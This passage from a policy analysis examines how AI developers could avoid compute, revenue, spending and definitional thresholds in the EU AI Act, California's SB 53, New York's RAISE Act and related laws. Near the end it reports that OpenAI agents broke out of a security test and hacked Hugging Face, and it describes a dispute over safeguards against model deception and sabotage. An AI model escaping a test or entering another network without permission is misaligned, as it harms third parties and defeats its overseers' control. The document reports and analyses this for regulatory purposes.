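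The EU has not closed this gap. The Commission counts the compute that a teacher model uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, never sells it, and uses it to produce a student with a total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The student is below the EU threshold, and the teacher may also be outside the rules, which apply to models placed on the market. The Commission does treat a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to a product, but nobody has tested whether teaching another model qualifies.

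The Commission's broad view of what counts as a single model adds to the uncertainty. Its guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and they treat all later development by the same provider as part of the original model. On that reading, a student model might inherit its teacher's status, although the annex excludes the teacher's training from the student's compute total. A drafter should state which rule prevails.

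In California, a company that trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. But it must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model. A student model distilled from the teacher with 2 × 10^25 operations would probably not count as a frontier model, unless a court regarded distillation as a "material modification" of the teacher.

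Pistillo and Villalobos propose two possible fixes. The first would cover any student model whose teacher model was above the threshold. The second would divide the threshold by ten for models built with these techniques, which would lower it to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

Pistillo and Villalobos have weak evidence for dividing the threshold by ten. Their examples mix two different quantities, the size of the student model and the compute used to train it. Several involve versions of BERT, a language model that was already old when they wrote. Kickstarted models needed only about a tenth of the steps to match models trained from scratch, but this was in reinforcement learning experiments, not large language model training. Pistillo and Villalobos also plot results in which the best distilled language models matched others with 60% less compute. That saving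 would justify dividing the threshold by 2.5, to 4 × 10^25 in the United States. They acknowledge that most of the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings.

Covering student models of large teachers avoids the need for such a number, but would be too broad on its own. It would cover models small enough to run on a phone, and models from firms that bought a few outputs from a leading developer's service. A narrower rule could presume that a student is covered if the same developer or an affiliate trained the teacher, and let the developer rebut this with test results.

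### Enlarging an existing model

Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained.

Enlarging a trained model and then training it further could keep it below a threshold if the law counted only the second stage. The Commission has closed that gap by also counting the compute used to train any weights from which a new model starts. SB 53 probably has the same effect, since it is hard to describe enlarging a model as anything but a material modification.

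Total training compute may still be lower than it would have been without the technique. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates of compute savings between 20% and 76%, and proposed a special threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU. A more cautious version would use 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24. The 76% figure comes from the model DeiT-B. The same method saved only 39% on a version of BERT, and none of these experiments approached the scale of a frontier model.

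Two-stage training doesn't seem to need its own threshold. Once the law counts the compute used in both stages, any remaining saving is an ordinary efficiency gain, and the remedy is to lower the threshold for everyone. Separate thresholds for particular techniques would give developers a reason to dispute which technique they had used.

### Compute spent when the model answers

Running a trained model is called inference. A developer can often improve answers by using more compute on each request, for instance by having the model produce many attempts and selecting the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than the efficient level can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. The limit is higher in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to 1 million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase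 in training compute.

None of the laws they examined counts this compute, and neither does SB 53. The Commission counts inference only when it produces private data for training.

The proposed fix is to convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP whose extra inference compute was equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute would count as 10^26 FLOP and cross the EU threshold. Drafters should not copy the proposal's worked example, because it describes an increase in inference compute from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), when it is four.

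The larger difficulty is that the exchange rate between training and inference compute varies by task, and the estimates of it date from 2023. The compute spent on each request can also change after release, sometimes at the customer's choice, so the same model might exceed the threshold on a hard question but not on an easy one. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the expense might discourage developers from relying on extra inference. However, they noted that OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was designed to use it, and models that reason at length before answering have since become common products.

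Training thresholds should probably exclude the compute used for inference. A drafter can address inference compute by requiring developers to test a covered model with at least as much compute per request as customers can buy. That requirement doesn't apply to models below the threshold, so a regulator needs another basis for regulating them.

### Detecting split training

If a law counts each training run separately, a developer can stay under a compute threshold by dividing its training into stages, which is legal avoidance. A cumulative count removes that advantage unless the developer also hides or misreports some of the runs, which is evasion. The rule's effectiveness then depends on whether anyone can detect the evasion.

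Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation. The term comes from finance, where "structuring" means breaking up a large payment so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. They conclude that cloud companies could probably detect compute structuring, assuming that fewer than ten of these companies can host frontier training, that each records basic technical measurements and verifies its customers' identities, and that they share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator. They also assume that developers want to finish a model within about 18 months, since a much slower project would fall behind the field.

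Seferis and Fist say that cloud companies already collect most of the measurements. Information sharing is only partly in place, and they regard it as more a political problem than a technical one, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. A legislature can help by requiring cloud companies to keep the records and giving a regulator the power to combine them. Developers that own their data centres would need separate reporting duties, because no outside cloud company sees their work.

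### Whether compute thresholds decay

Even a complete count may become less useful over time. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Hooker's objection that many techniques "dramatically improve performance" without adding to training compute. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argued that banking law can use size as a threshold because banks generally want to grow, whereas compute is a cost that every developer wants to reduce. A compute threshold therefore gives developers another reason to use less of it.

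Ball thought legislators had two unattractive choices. If they raise the threshold as the leading models grow, the rule covers only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they keep the threshold fixed, the rule gradually spreads to much of the industry.

The EU has been moving towards the second outcome. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Pistillo and Villalobos defended their lower thresholds partly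 on the ground that fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 as of the end of 2024, but that count is now too old to rely on.

Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold may need to be lowered or raised over time. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. Evidence that models just above it are harmless is a reason to raise it, as is the arrival of small firms that can't easily bear the regulatory burden. A law can also regulate companies instead of individual models, which makes each model's compute count less important.

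Ball's position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than the title of his essay suggests. He would stop using compute thresholds to trigger regulation of models, but would allow reporting requirements at the level of the leading models, which is close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler propose. The case for a threshold is strong if crossing it triggers reporting and testing, but much weaker if crossing it alone triggers costly restrictions.

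Given Ball's argument about cost, a fall in a developer's compute is not by itself evidence of gaming, even when a threshold is in force. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably needed less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. No American law attached duties to a compute threshold at the time, since the federal order was no longer in force and California's governor did not approve SB 53 until September 29. The EU's threshold had applied since August 2, but a cut avoids its duties only if the total ends below 10^25. OpenAI could have been preparing for future rules, but wanting a better model for less money is enough to explain the fall.

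## Setting revenue, user and company-size tests

As training gets cheaper, more companies cross a fixed compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of these models' developers will be small firms. The three state laws therefore add a revenue test and reserve the heavier duties for developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the legislature's reason was to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

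The $500 million revenue threshold came out of bargaining. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the changes made to answer the bill's opponents. One raised the threshold from $100 million. Another removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, so only the legislature can now change the threshold.

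A developer below the revenue threshold does not have to produce a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, or send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. In New York, it also does not have to file a disclosure statement or pay a share of the regulator's costs.

### Counting affiliates' revenue

SB 53 applies the heavier duties to a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, directly or through intermediaries.

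Suppose the hypothetical company, with its $700 million in revenue, splits into two companies under one parent. One trains the models and sells access to other businesses, and the other sells subscriptions to the public. Each has $350 million in revenue.

| | Without aggregation | With aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that counts for the training company | $350 million | $700 million |
| Above $500 million? | No | Yes |
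| Its duties in California | Basic report on each new model; incident reports | The same, plus a safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and regular reports on internal use |

The second company has not trained any models, so it is not a frontier developer under either method. The number of companies makes no difference when revenue is aggregated, because ten subsidiaries earning $70 million each would produce the same total.

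New York and Illinois use the same test, but the provisions around it differ, and New York's are the most useful to copy. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which SB 53's definitions do not. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, has the same phrase. This wording might allow a regulator to treat two companies that share a training run as a single developer. That would close a gap in SB 53, which combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute.

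New York also makes it easier to find affiliates. A privately held large developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. It must file again whenever ownership of the model changes.

None of the three laws defines "control". If two investors each own half of a developer, each could argue that it does not control the developer, which would then count neither investor's revenue. A drafter can define control as holding a set percentage of votes or having a contract that gives one company the final say over another's decisions.

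### Selling through an independent company

Affiliate clauses do not cover companies linked only by a contract. Suppose the hypothetical company stops selling its model and licenses it to an independent distributor. Customers pay the distributor $700 million a year. The distributor keeps $250 million for running the service and pays the developer the remaining $450 million. The developer's revenue is now below the threshold, although the same people use the same model. The distributor has no duties because it has not trained a model.

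New York's attorney general could argue that the two companies are acting in concert, but an ordinary licence between independent firms is weak evidence of that. A drafter could instead count everything customers pay for access to the developer's models, regardless of which company collects the money. The developer would need sales figures from its distributors, but licence agreements often already require distributors to report these when the fee depends on sales.

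There is no documented case of an AI developer licensing a model to stay below a revenue threshold. Under present laws this would be strange, because the developer would give a distributor a large part of its income to avoid some reporting. But developers license models for ordinary commercial reasons, and some may fall below the threshold as a result without intending to.

### A laboratory with money but no revenue

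A revenue test can also miss a well-funded developer that has done nothing to avoid it. A new laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, spend it on chips and staff, and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations before it has anything on sale. Its revenue would be zero, and if no investor controlled it, it would have no affiliates whose revenue could count.

Under SB 53, this laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one, and it has even fewer obligations than a small company with a product. It does not have to publish anything until it makes a model available to a third party, and it does not have to tell the state about the risks of using the model internally. It must still report critical safety incidents, but New York could not seek civil penalties if it did not.

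A revenue test can miss a well-funded developer that the law was meant to cover, even if the developer isn't trying to avoid regulation. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $1 billion that year without a product on the market. Nothing suggests that it delayed selling to avoid regulation, and the American state laws did not yet exist. Few companies would give up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid writing a safety framework.

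A smaller gap remains after sales begin, because all three laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year. A laboratory that launches a product in January 2027 and earns $2 billion by December does not become a large developer until 2028. The earlier Illinois text adds another 90 days before a newly large developer must arrange its first audit. A drafter could shorten the delay by testing revenue over the last four quarters.

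The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor first signed would have covered the laboratory. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, it defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopted California's revenue test instead. Matching California reduced the scope for arbitrage between the two states, but New York gave up the better measure of a developer's resources.

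California's yearly review of its definitions could correct this, because the Department of Technology must consider whether the definition of a large frontier developer reaches "well-resourced" developers. A company's revenue can be very different from how much it can spend on a model. The department must also favour tests that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify.

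### How many app stores did Apple have?

Any size test also needs a rule for what counts as one company or one product. AI regulators have not yet had to decide such a dispute, but the European Commission has, under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The Act imposes competition duties on very large technology companies, known as gatekeepers, for each "core platform service" that the Commission designates, such as an app store or a web browser.

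The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two sets of thresholds. The company must have had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The service must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Apple easily met the first set, so the dispute was about the user numbers and therefore about what counted as one service.

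Apple argued that it ran five app stores, one each for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple TV and Apple Watch. It also argued that Safari was three browsers, one each for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. By Apple's count, only the iPhone versions passed the thresholds. Apple would still have been a gatekeeper, but its duties for app stores and browsers would have applied only to the iPhone versions.

In its designation decision of September 5, 2023, the Commission rejected both arguments. An annex to the Act treats services of the same type as distinct if users or businesses use them for different purposes. The Commission found that the App Store had the same purpose on every device, connecting app developers with people who want apps, and that Safari let people browse the web on all of them. Apple's marketing had used the line "Same Safari. Different device." The Commission therefore designated the App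 Store and Safari as one service each. Apple challenged the App Store finding in the EU's General Court, so a drafter who relies on it should check the outcome.

Separate treatment did help Apple with its operating systems for a time. The Commission treated the iPad's operating system, iPadOS, as distinct from the iPhone's iOS, and iPadOS had too few end users to meet the threshold. But the Act lets the Commission designate a service below the thresholds after an investigation. It designated iPadOS in April 2024, after finding that it had eleven times the required number of business users and that its number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to rise.

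Article 13 of the Act forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services by contractual, commercial, technical or other means in order to circumvent the thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does this. It did not need to accuse Apple of splitting its services, because Apple's products had come in separate versions since before the Act existed and Apple was only disputing how to describe them. The case shows that a large company will argue over what counts as one service when duties depend on it, but it is not evidence that companies restructure.

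The purpose rule is probably more useful to a drafter than the ban, because it applies whatever the company's motive. A regulator who relies on the ban has to show why the company split its service. Like a general anti-avoidance rule, the ban still helps against arrangements that the drafter did not foresee.

The purpose test would need changing for AI. Suppose a law applied to services with more than 45 million users, and a developer offered the same model as a chatbot, a programming tool and a writing assistant, each with 20 million users. People use these products for different purposes, so the European test might treat them as three services below the threshold. If the danger comes from the model, the law should count everyone who uses any product built on it. The total would be 60 million, or fewer if some people use more than one product.

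### Disputes over who counts as a user

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and other online risks, also uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users. Platforms above it must assess and reduce the risks they create for society. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods and hosts other sellers. The Act's platform rules cover only what those other sellers post.

More than 83 million people a month used Zalando's site. The company argued that only about 30 million should count, an estimate based on the other sellers' share of the value of its sales. The Commission counted all 83 million and designated Zalando in April 2023. The General Court upheld the decision in September 2025. It held that because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the other sellers' information, the Commission was entitled to treat all of them as having seen it. Zalando said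 that it would appeal.

The share of sales was a poor measure of the number of users, because a shopper who looks at another seller's coat and buys nothing is still a user but adds nothing to sales. The judgment also gives companies a reason to keep better records, since they bear the consequences if they can't separate their users.

An AI law with a user test would produce similar disputes. A developer might put a chatbot in an office program with 100 million subscribers and report as users only the 10 million who typed a question that month. Other subscribers might use the AI without knowing it, because the program summarises their email automatically. The law should specify whether they count as users. It could then presume that every subscriber is a user unless the developer's records show otherwise.

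User numbers are a reasonable measure of how many people a faulty product could affect, but a poor measure of the catastrophic risks that the state laws address. A model with very few users could still help one of them make a weapon, and a laboratory with no product would have no users.

### Regulating the developer by what it spends

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating any developer whose total spending on AI passes a certain amount, whatever the size of its individual models. Their sample text covers an "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that a legislature could count only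 spending on compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's best argument is that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. A rule triggered by a model's compute might not cover any of these cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. American law regulates drugs product by product because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight.

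The proposal also avoids the hardest questions about counting compute and models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it would almost certainly not have met the compute threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Its compute would not matter under their approach. A regulator also would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because the developer would report at regular intervals on everything it was training or using.

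Suppose the hypothetical company spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, including the $500 million training run. Shortening the run by a tenth saves $50 million, which leaves the company's spending at $1.15 billion, still above the $1 billion threshold. Dividing the training into stages, or using a large model to train a small one, doesn't get the company under the threshold either. Licensing the model to a distributor reduces its revenue but not its research spending. The laboratory that raised $3 billion is covered as soon as it plans to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

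However, the sample text has no affiliate clause. If the hypothetical company moved half of its research to a sister company, each would spend $600 million and neither would be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection and reply that courts can already look past such arrangements, including by "piercing the veil", which means disregarding the separation between a company and its owners. They add that bad-faith attempts would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

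The second reply is better because courts pierce the corporate veil reluctantly, and usually only after a long lawsuit, while SB 53's affiliate clause addresses the same problem in a few words. Ball and Ramakrishnan would probably accept such a clause, since they write elsewhere of regulating "related entities acting in concert".

Even with an affiliate clause, a company could understate its spending on AI research. If engineers spend part of the week training a model and the rest improving a product, the company decides how to record their time. It might also buy chip time at half price from a cloud company that owns a minority stake in it, so that $600 million of computing appears as $300 million. A drafter can require market prices for such deals, as tax authorities do for trade between related companies, though those authorities often have to argue about what the market price is. Tax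 law also provides a check, because a company that claims tax relief on research spending can't easily tell an AI regulator that the same spending was something else.

| Step or situation | Revenue test with affiliates, as in the state laws | Spending test, as in the sample text |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the business between sister companies | No effect | May put both outside |
| Licensing the model to an independent seller | May put the developer outside | No effect |
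| Having no revenue | Puts the developer outside | No effect |
| Recording research as something else, or buying compute below market price | No effect | May put the developer outside |

The more serious weakness is that a $1 billion threshold misses developers that spend less. If the hypothetical company spent $500 million on its run and $300 million on other research, the sample rule would not cover it, although the state laws do today. The rule would also miss most fast followers, which have more reason than the leaders to game regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate those companies.

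They also mention a hybrid, in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under regulation. This would keep the followers under regulation, but developers would again have an incentive to stop a training run just below the threshold. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly reduces that incentive by treating a model as a frontier model if it passes either 10^26 operations or $100 million in compute cost. The hypothetical company's shortened run would still cost $450 million, so the bill would cover it.

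The simplest fix for the heavier duties in the state laws is to keep the revenue test and add a spending test as an alternative. A frontier developer would count as large if its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue or spent more than, say, $300 million a year on AI research. The spending figure can be much lower than Ball and Ramakrishnan's because the compute threshold already excludes most small firms. The spending test would cover a laboratory with no revenue and a developer that sells through a distributor. A startup that trained one model above 10^26 operations on a smaller budget would still have only the lighter duties.

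## Writing definitions and exemptions

A company can exceed every compute, revenue and spending threshold and still fall outside a law, because its product or activity must also fit the law's definitions. Changing a description is usually much cheaper than changing a model. Shortening its training run cost the hypothetical company a net $33 million, while rewriting the product description might take a lawyer a few days, though a court could reject the new wording.

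Yew and colleagues sort avoision under the EU AI Act by the part of the law it targets. A firm can try to avoid all of the Act's duties by staying outside its scope. It can claim an exemption from some or all of them. Or it can move itself or its product into a category with lighter duties.

### A human reviewer placed after the system

The Act's scope depends on its definition of an AI system, a "machine-based system" that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Suppose a lender uses software that scores loan applicants, and adds an employee who looks at each score and clicks "approve" or "refuse". The lender could argue that the system is neither fully machine-based nor autonomous, because the software only advises and a person decides. Yew and colleagues call the added person a human "veneer". Adding this person may barely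 reduce the danger, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice and pass on its errors.

This argument looks weak given the Act's wording. The definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs it covers, and "varying levels" of autonomy would seem to include low ones. A reviewer may be more useful for keeping a system out of the high-risk category, which excludes some systems that do not materially influence a decision, and the provider makes the first assessment. This would not help the lender, though, because a system that profiles people in a high-risk field always counts as high-risk.

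A company could also combine an AI model with ordinary software to try to avoid the Act. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people, so the company might have a model tag each application and then use a fixed formula to turn the tags into a score. Yew and colleagues want lawmakers to clarify that such combinations remain within scope. Lawmakers could do this by applying the law to any product with an AI component whose output affects the result.

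### Research and open-source labels

The Act exempts AI systems and models whose "sole purpose" is scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues point out that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could run a project as research, free of the Act's requirements, while knowing that its data or models might later be used in a product. As a precedent they cite Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in international whaling rules. But American courts have rejected claims to an experimental-use exemption from patent law by defendants whose work increased their revenue.

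Yew and colleagues also object to firms that use the exemption and keep their findings secret. Secrecy may frustrate the EU's support for open science, but it does not by itself expose anyone to a dangerous product, so the movement of research into products matters more for safety. Because a company's purpose is hard to prove, the exemption could end once a product contains a model or data set from an exempt project, which an inspector can check. The law could also require the company to keep records during the research so that it can comply later.

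The open-source exemptions offer less to frontier developers, because developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must meet all their obligations even if anyone can download the models. High-risk open-source systems are not exempt either. Smaller developers have more to gain from what critics call "open-washing", which means describing a model as open-source while withholding documentation or attaching a restrictive licence. Yew and colleagues criticised the Act for not defining a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 have since partly addressed this by ruling out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use.

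### A narrow statement of intended use

The Act places its heaviest duties on the "provider", which develops a system and sells it under its own name. A "deployer", which uses the system, has lighter duties. If a deployer changes a system's intended purpose and the new use is high-risk, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. Yew and colleagues argue that this gives providers a reason to avoid thinking broadly about how customers will use their products.

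If a company sells a tool "for sorting office documents" and an employer uses it to rank job applications, which is a high-risk use, the employer becomes the provider. It takes on the provider's duties, although it probably knows little about the model and cannot test it properly. If the seller had listed recruitment among the tool's purposes, the seller would have had those duties.

The Act limits this tactic by counting sales material as evidence of intended purpose, so a provider cannot advertise its product to recruiters and disclaim recruitment in the manual. But a provider that learns that many customers use the product to rank job applicants can still leave that use out of its description. A drafter could extend the definition of intended purpose to any use that the provider knows is common.

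A broad description can also reduce a company's duties. Education is a high-risk field, so a system built for grading students faces heavy requirements. A company could face fewer by presenting its product as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools. Yew and colleagues note that developers already promote general-purpose models for education, though the size of the market is enough to explain that.

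A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. To avoid this, a deployer might steer the system with written instructions instead of retraining it, even when the effect is the same. A definition based on the change in the system's behaviour would treat both methods alike.

Yew and colleagues made these predictions before any court had interpreted the law, and they accept that judges' rulings may make some of the tactics implausible. They also had few real cases to draw on.

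### New York City's law on hiring tools

There is better field evidence on a narrower law, New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to obtain a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish it and notify applicants. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

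The law describes the technology broadly, and CIO Dive quotes it as covering "any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling" and other methods. But the tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

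Two employers might buy the same software. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and the CV 30% each, so the law applies. The other gives the score 30% and the interview and the CV 35% each, so it needs no audit, even though any bias in the software is the same. Applicants cannot see the weights, and there is no formal way under the law to challenge an employer's judgment about whether the law covers it.

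A missing audit does not prove that an employer is avoiding the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent notices by email, or posted the documents where the students could not find them. It may also have obtained an audit and kept it private. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers had stopped using the tools.

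There are signs that employers made use of the definition. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not really covered. Some companies told applicants on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the law. None of this shows how many employers changed their hiring process, or how they described it, to avoid being covered.

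The evidence of withheld audits is stronger. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for audits of tools within the law's scope and then declined to publish the results. Withholding these audits breaks the law rather than exploiting its definition. An employer could still prefer to do so, because an unfavourable audit may help an applicant sue for discrimination, while the theoretical maximum fine is $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, the customary warning level for discrimination, although auditors believed that many tools on the market would fail that test. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but the researchers could not prove that it was the cause.

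More audits appeared later. Metaxa et al. (2025) collected 116 that employers and others had made public by early November 2024, but nobody knew how many there should have been.

The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and in December 2025 judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city received two complaints in two years, and that it reviewed 32 companies and found one problem where the state's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to complain reached the right place. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble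 when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

The gap between one problem and 17 suggests that better inspection would have helped even under the existing definition. It would not have settled cases where employers could plausibly argue that the law did not apply. For those, the city could extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result, and require an employer that claims to be outside the law to file a short signed statement of its reasons. An employer that made this claim without filing a statement would then be in breach, and one that filed a false statement would be evading the law.

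### Labels on new models

Frontier developers have also used labels to justify delaying or omitting safety documents. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model, and about three weeks later it published the model card, which describes the model and its safety testing. Google told critics that it had tested the model and would publish the card when the model became generally available. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a comparable document, saying that it was not a frontier model. Both companies had voluntarily committed to report on safety, but no law in force at the time required either document, so neither company was gaming a legal rule.

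OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would be irrelevant under California's SB 53, which defines a frontier model by its training compute. Google's "experimental" label might still matter. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, but giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A developer could claim that millions of people using an experimental version are helping to evaluate it. Limiting the exclusion to a small number of named testers would rule out that claim.

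The first public dispute under SB 53 was about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework, as the Act requires, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

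OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not shown such autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the field in completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

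The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it, and improved autonomy may still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy, which is harder to defend. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it relied on substitute tests that had not produced a positive result, while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

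SB 53 makes this kind of dispute likely because the developer both writes the framework and interprets it first. An unclear condition can work like an exemption. A legislature could require developers to publish any clarification before the release it affects, and tell courts to read unclear terms in favour of more safeguards, much as courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer. However, developers might respond by promising less, since SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to them.

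### Models that never reach the market

Many duties in AI laws, like SB 53's transparency report, begin only when a company offers a model to others. The EU Act refers to placing a model on the market or putting a system into service. This approach suits products such as toasters, which can harm the public only after they are sold. An AI model can cause harm earlier, because its developer tests and uses it inside the company.

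In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Republican state attorneys general identified the models in the test as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI had called "even more capable", according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's SB 53. This is probably because the Act defines loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

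Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept the second model unreleased to avoid regulation. But a developer trying to avoid regulation could keep its strongest model inside the company and sell only the software, research or smaller models it produced. Existing law covers part of this gap. The Commission addresses internal use that is essential to a product, and SB 53 requires large developers to provide summaries of internal risks.

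Drafters could impose a few duties, such as security measures and incident reporting, on any developer that runs a model above the compute threshold, wherever it runs the model. The threshold would exempt most small experiments. The duty to report should depend on what the model did, such as entering another company's network without permission, and not on whether anyone was hurt.

### Precise rules and broad standards

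A legislature could avoid many arguments about definitions by imposing a broad duty, such as reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Lawyers call this a standard, and call a fixed test, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations, a rule. Relabelling a model does little to escape a standard, because a court looks at what the company did. But developers cannot be sure in advance what will satisfy a standard, and the state has to argue each case from the beginning. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive safely". The limit is easier to obey and enforce, even though it allows some dangerous driving and forbids some that is safe.

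The article calls a rule misspecified when it relies on a term or number that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is an extreme example. Congress allowed Americans to copy music at home, provided the price of digital recording equipment included a royalty. It expected digital tape recorders to become common and defined the equipment in great detail, but its definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on a computer hard drive.

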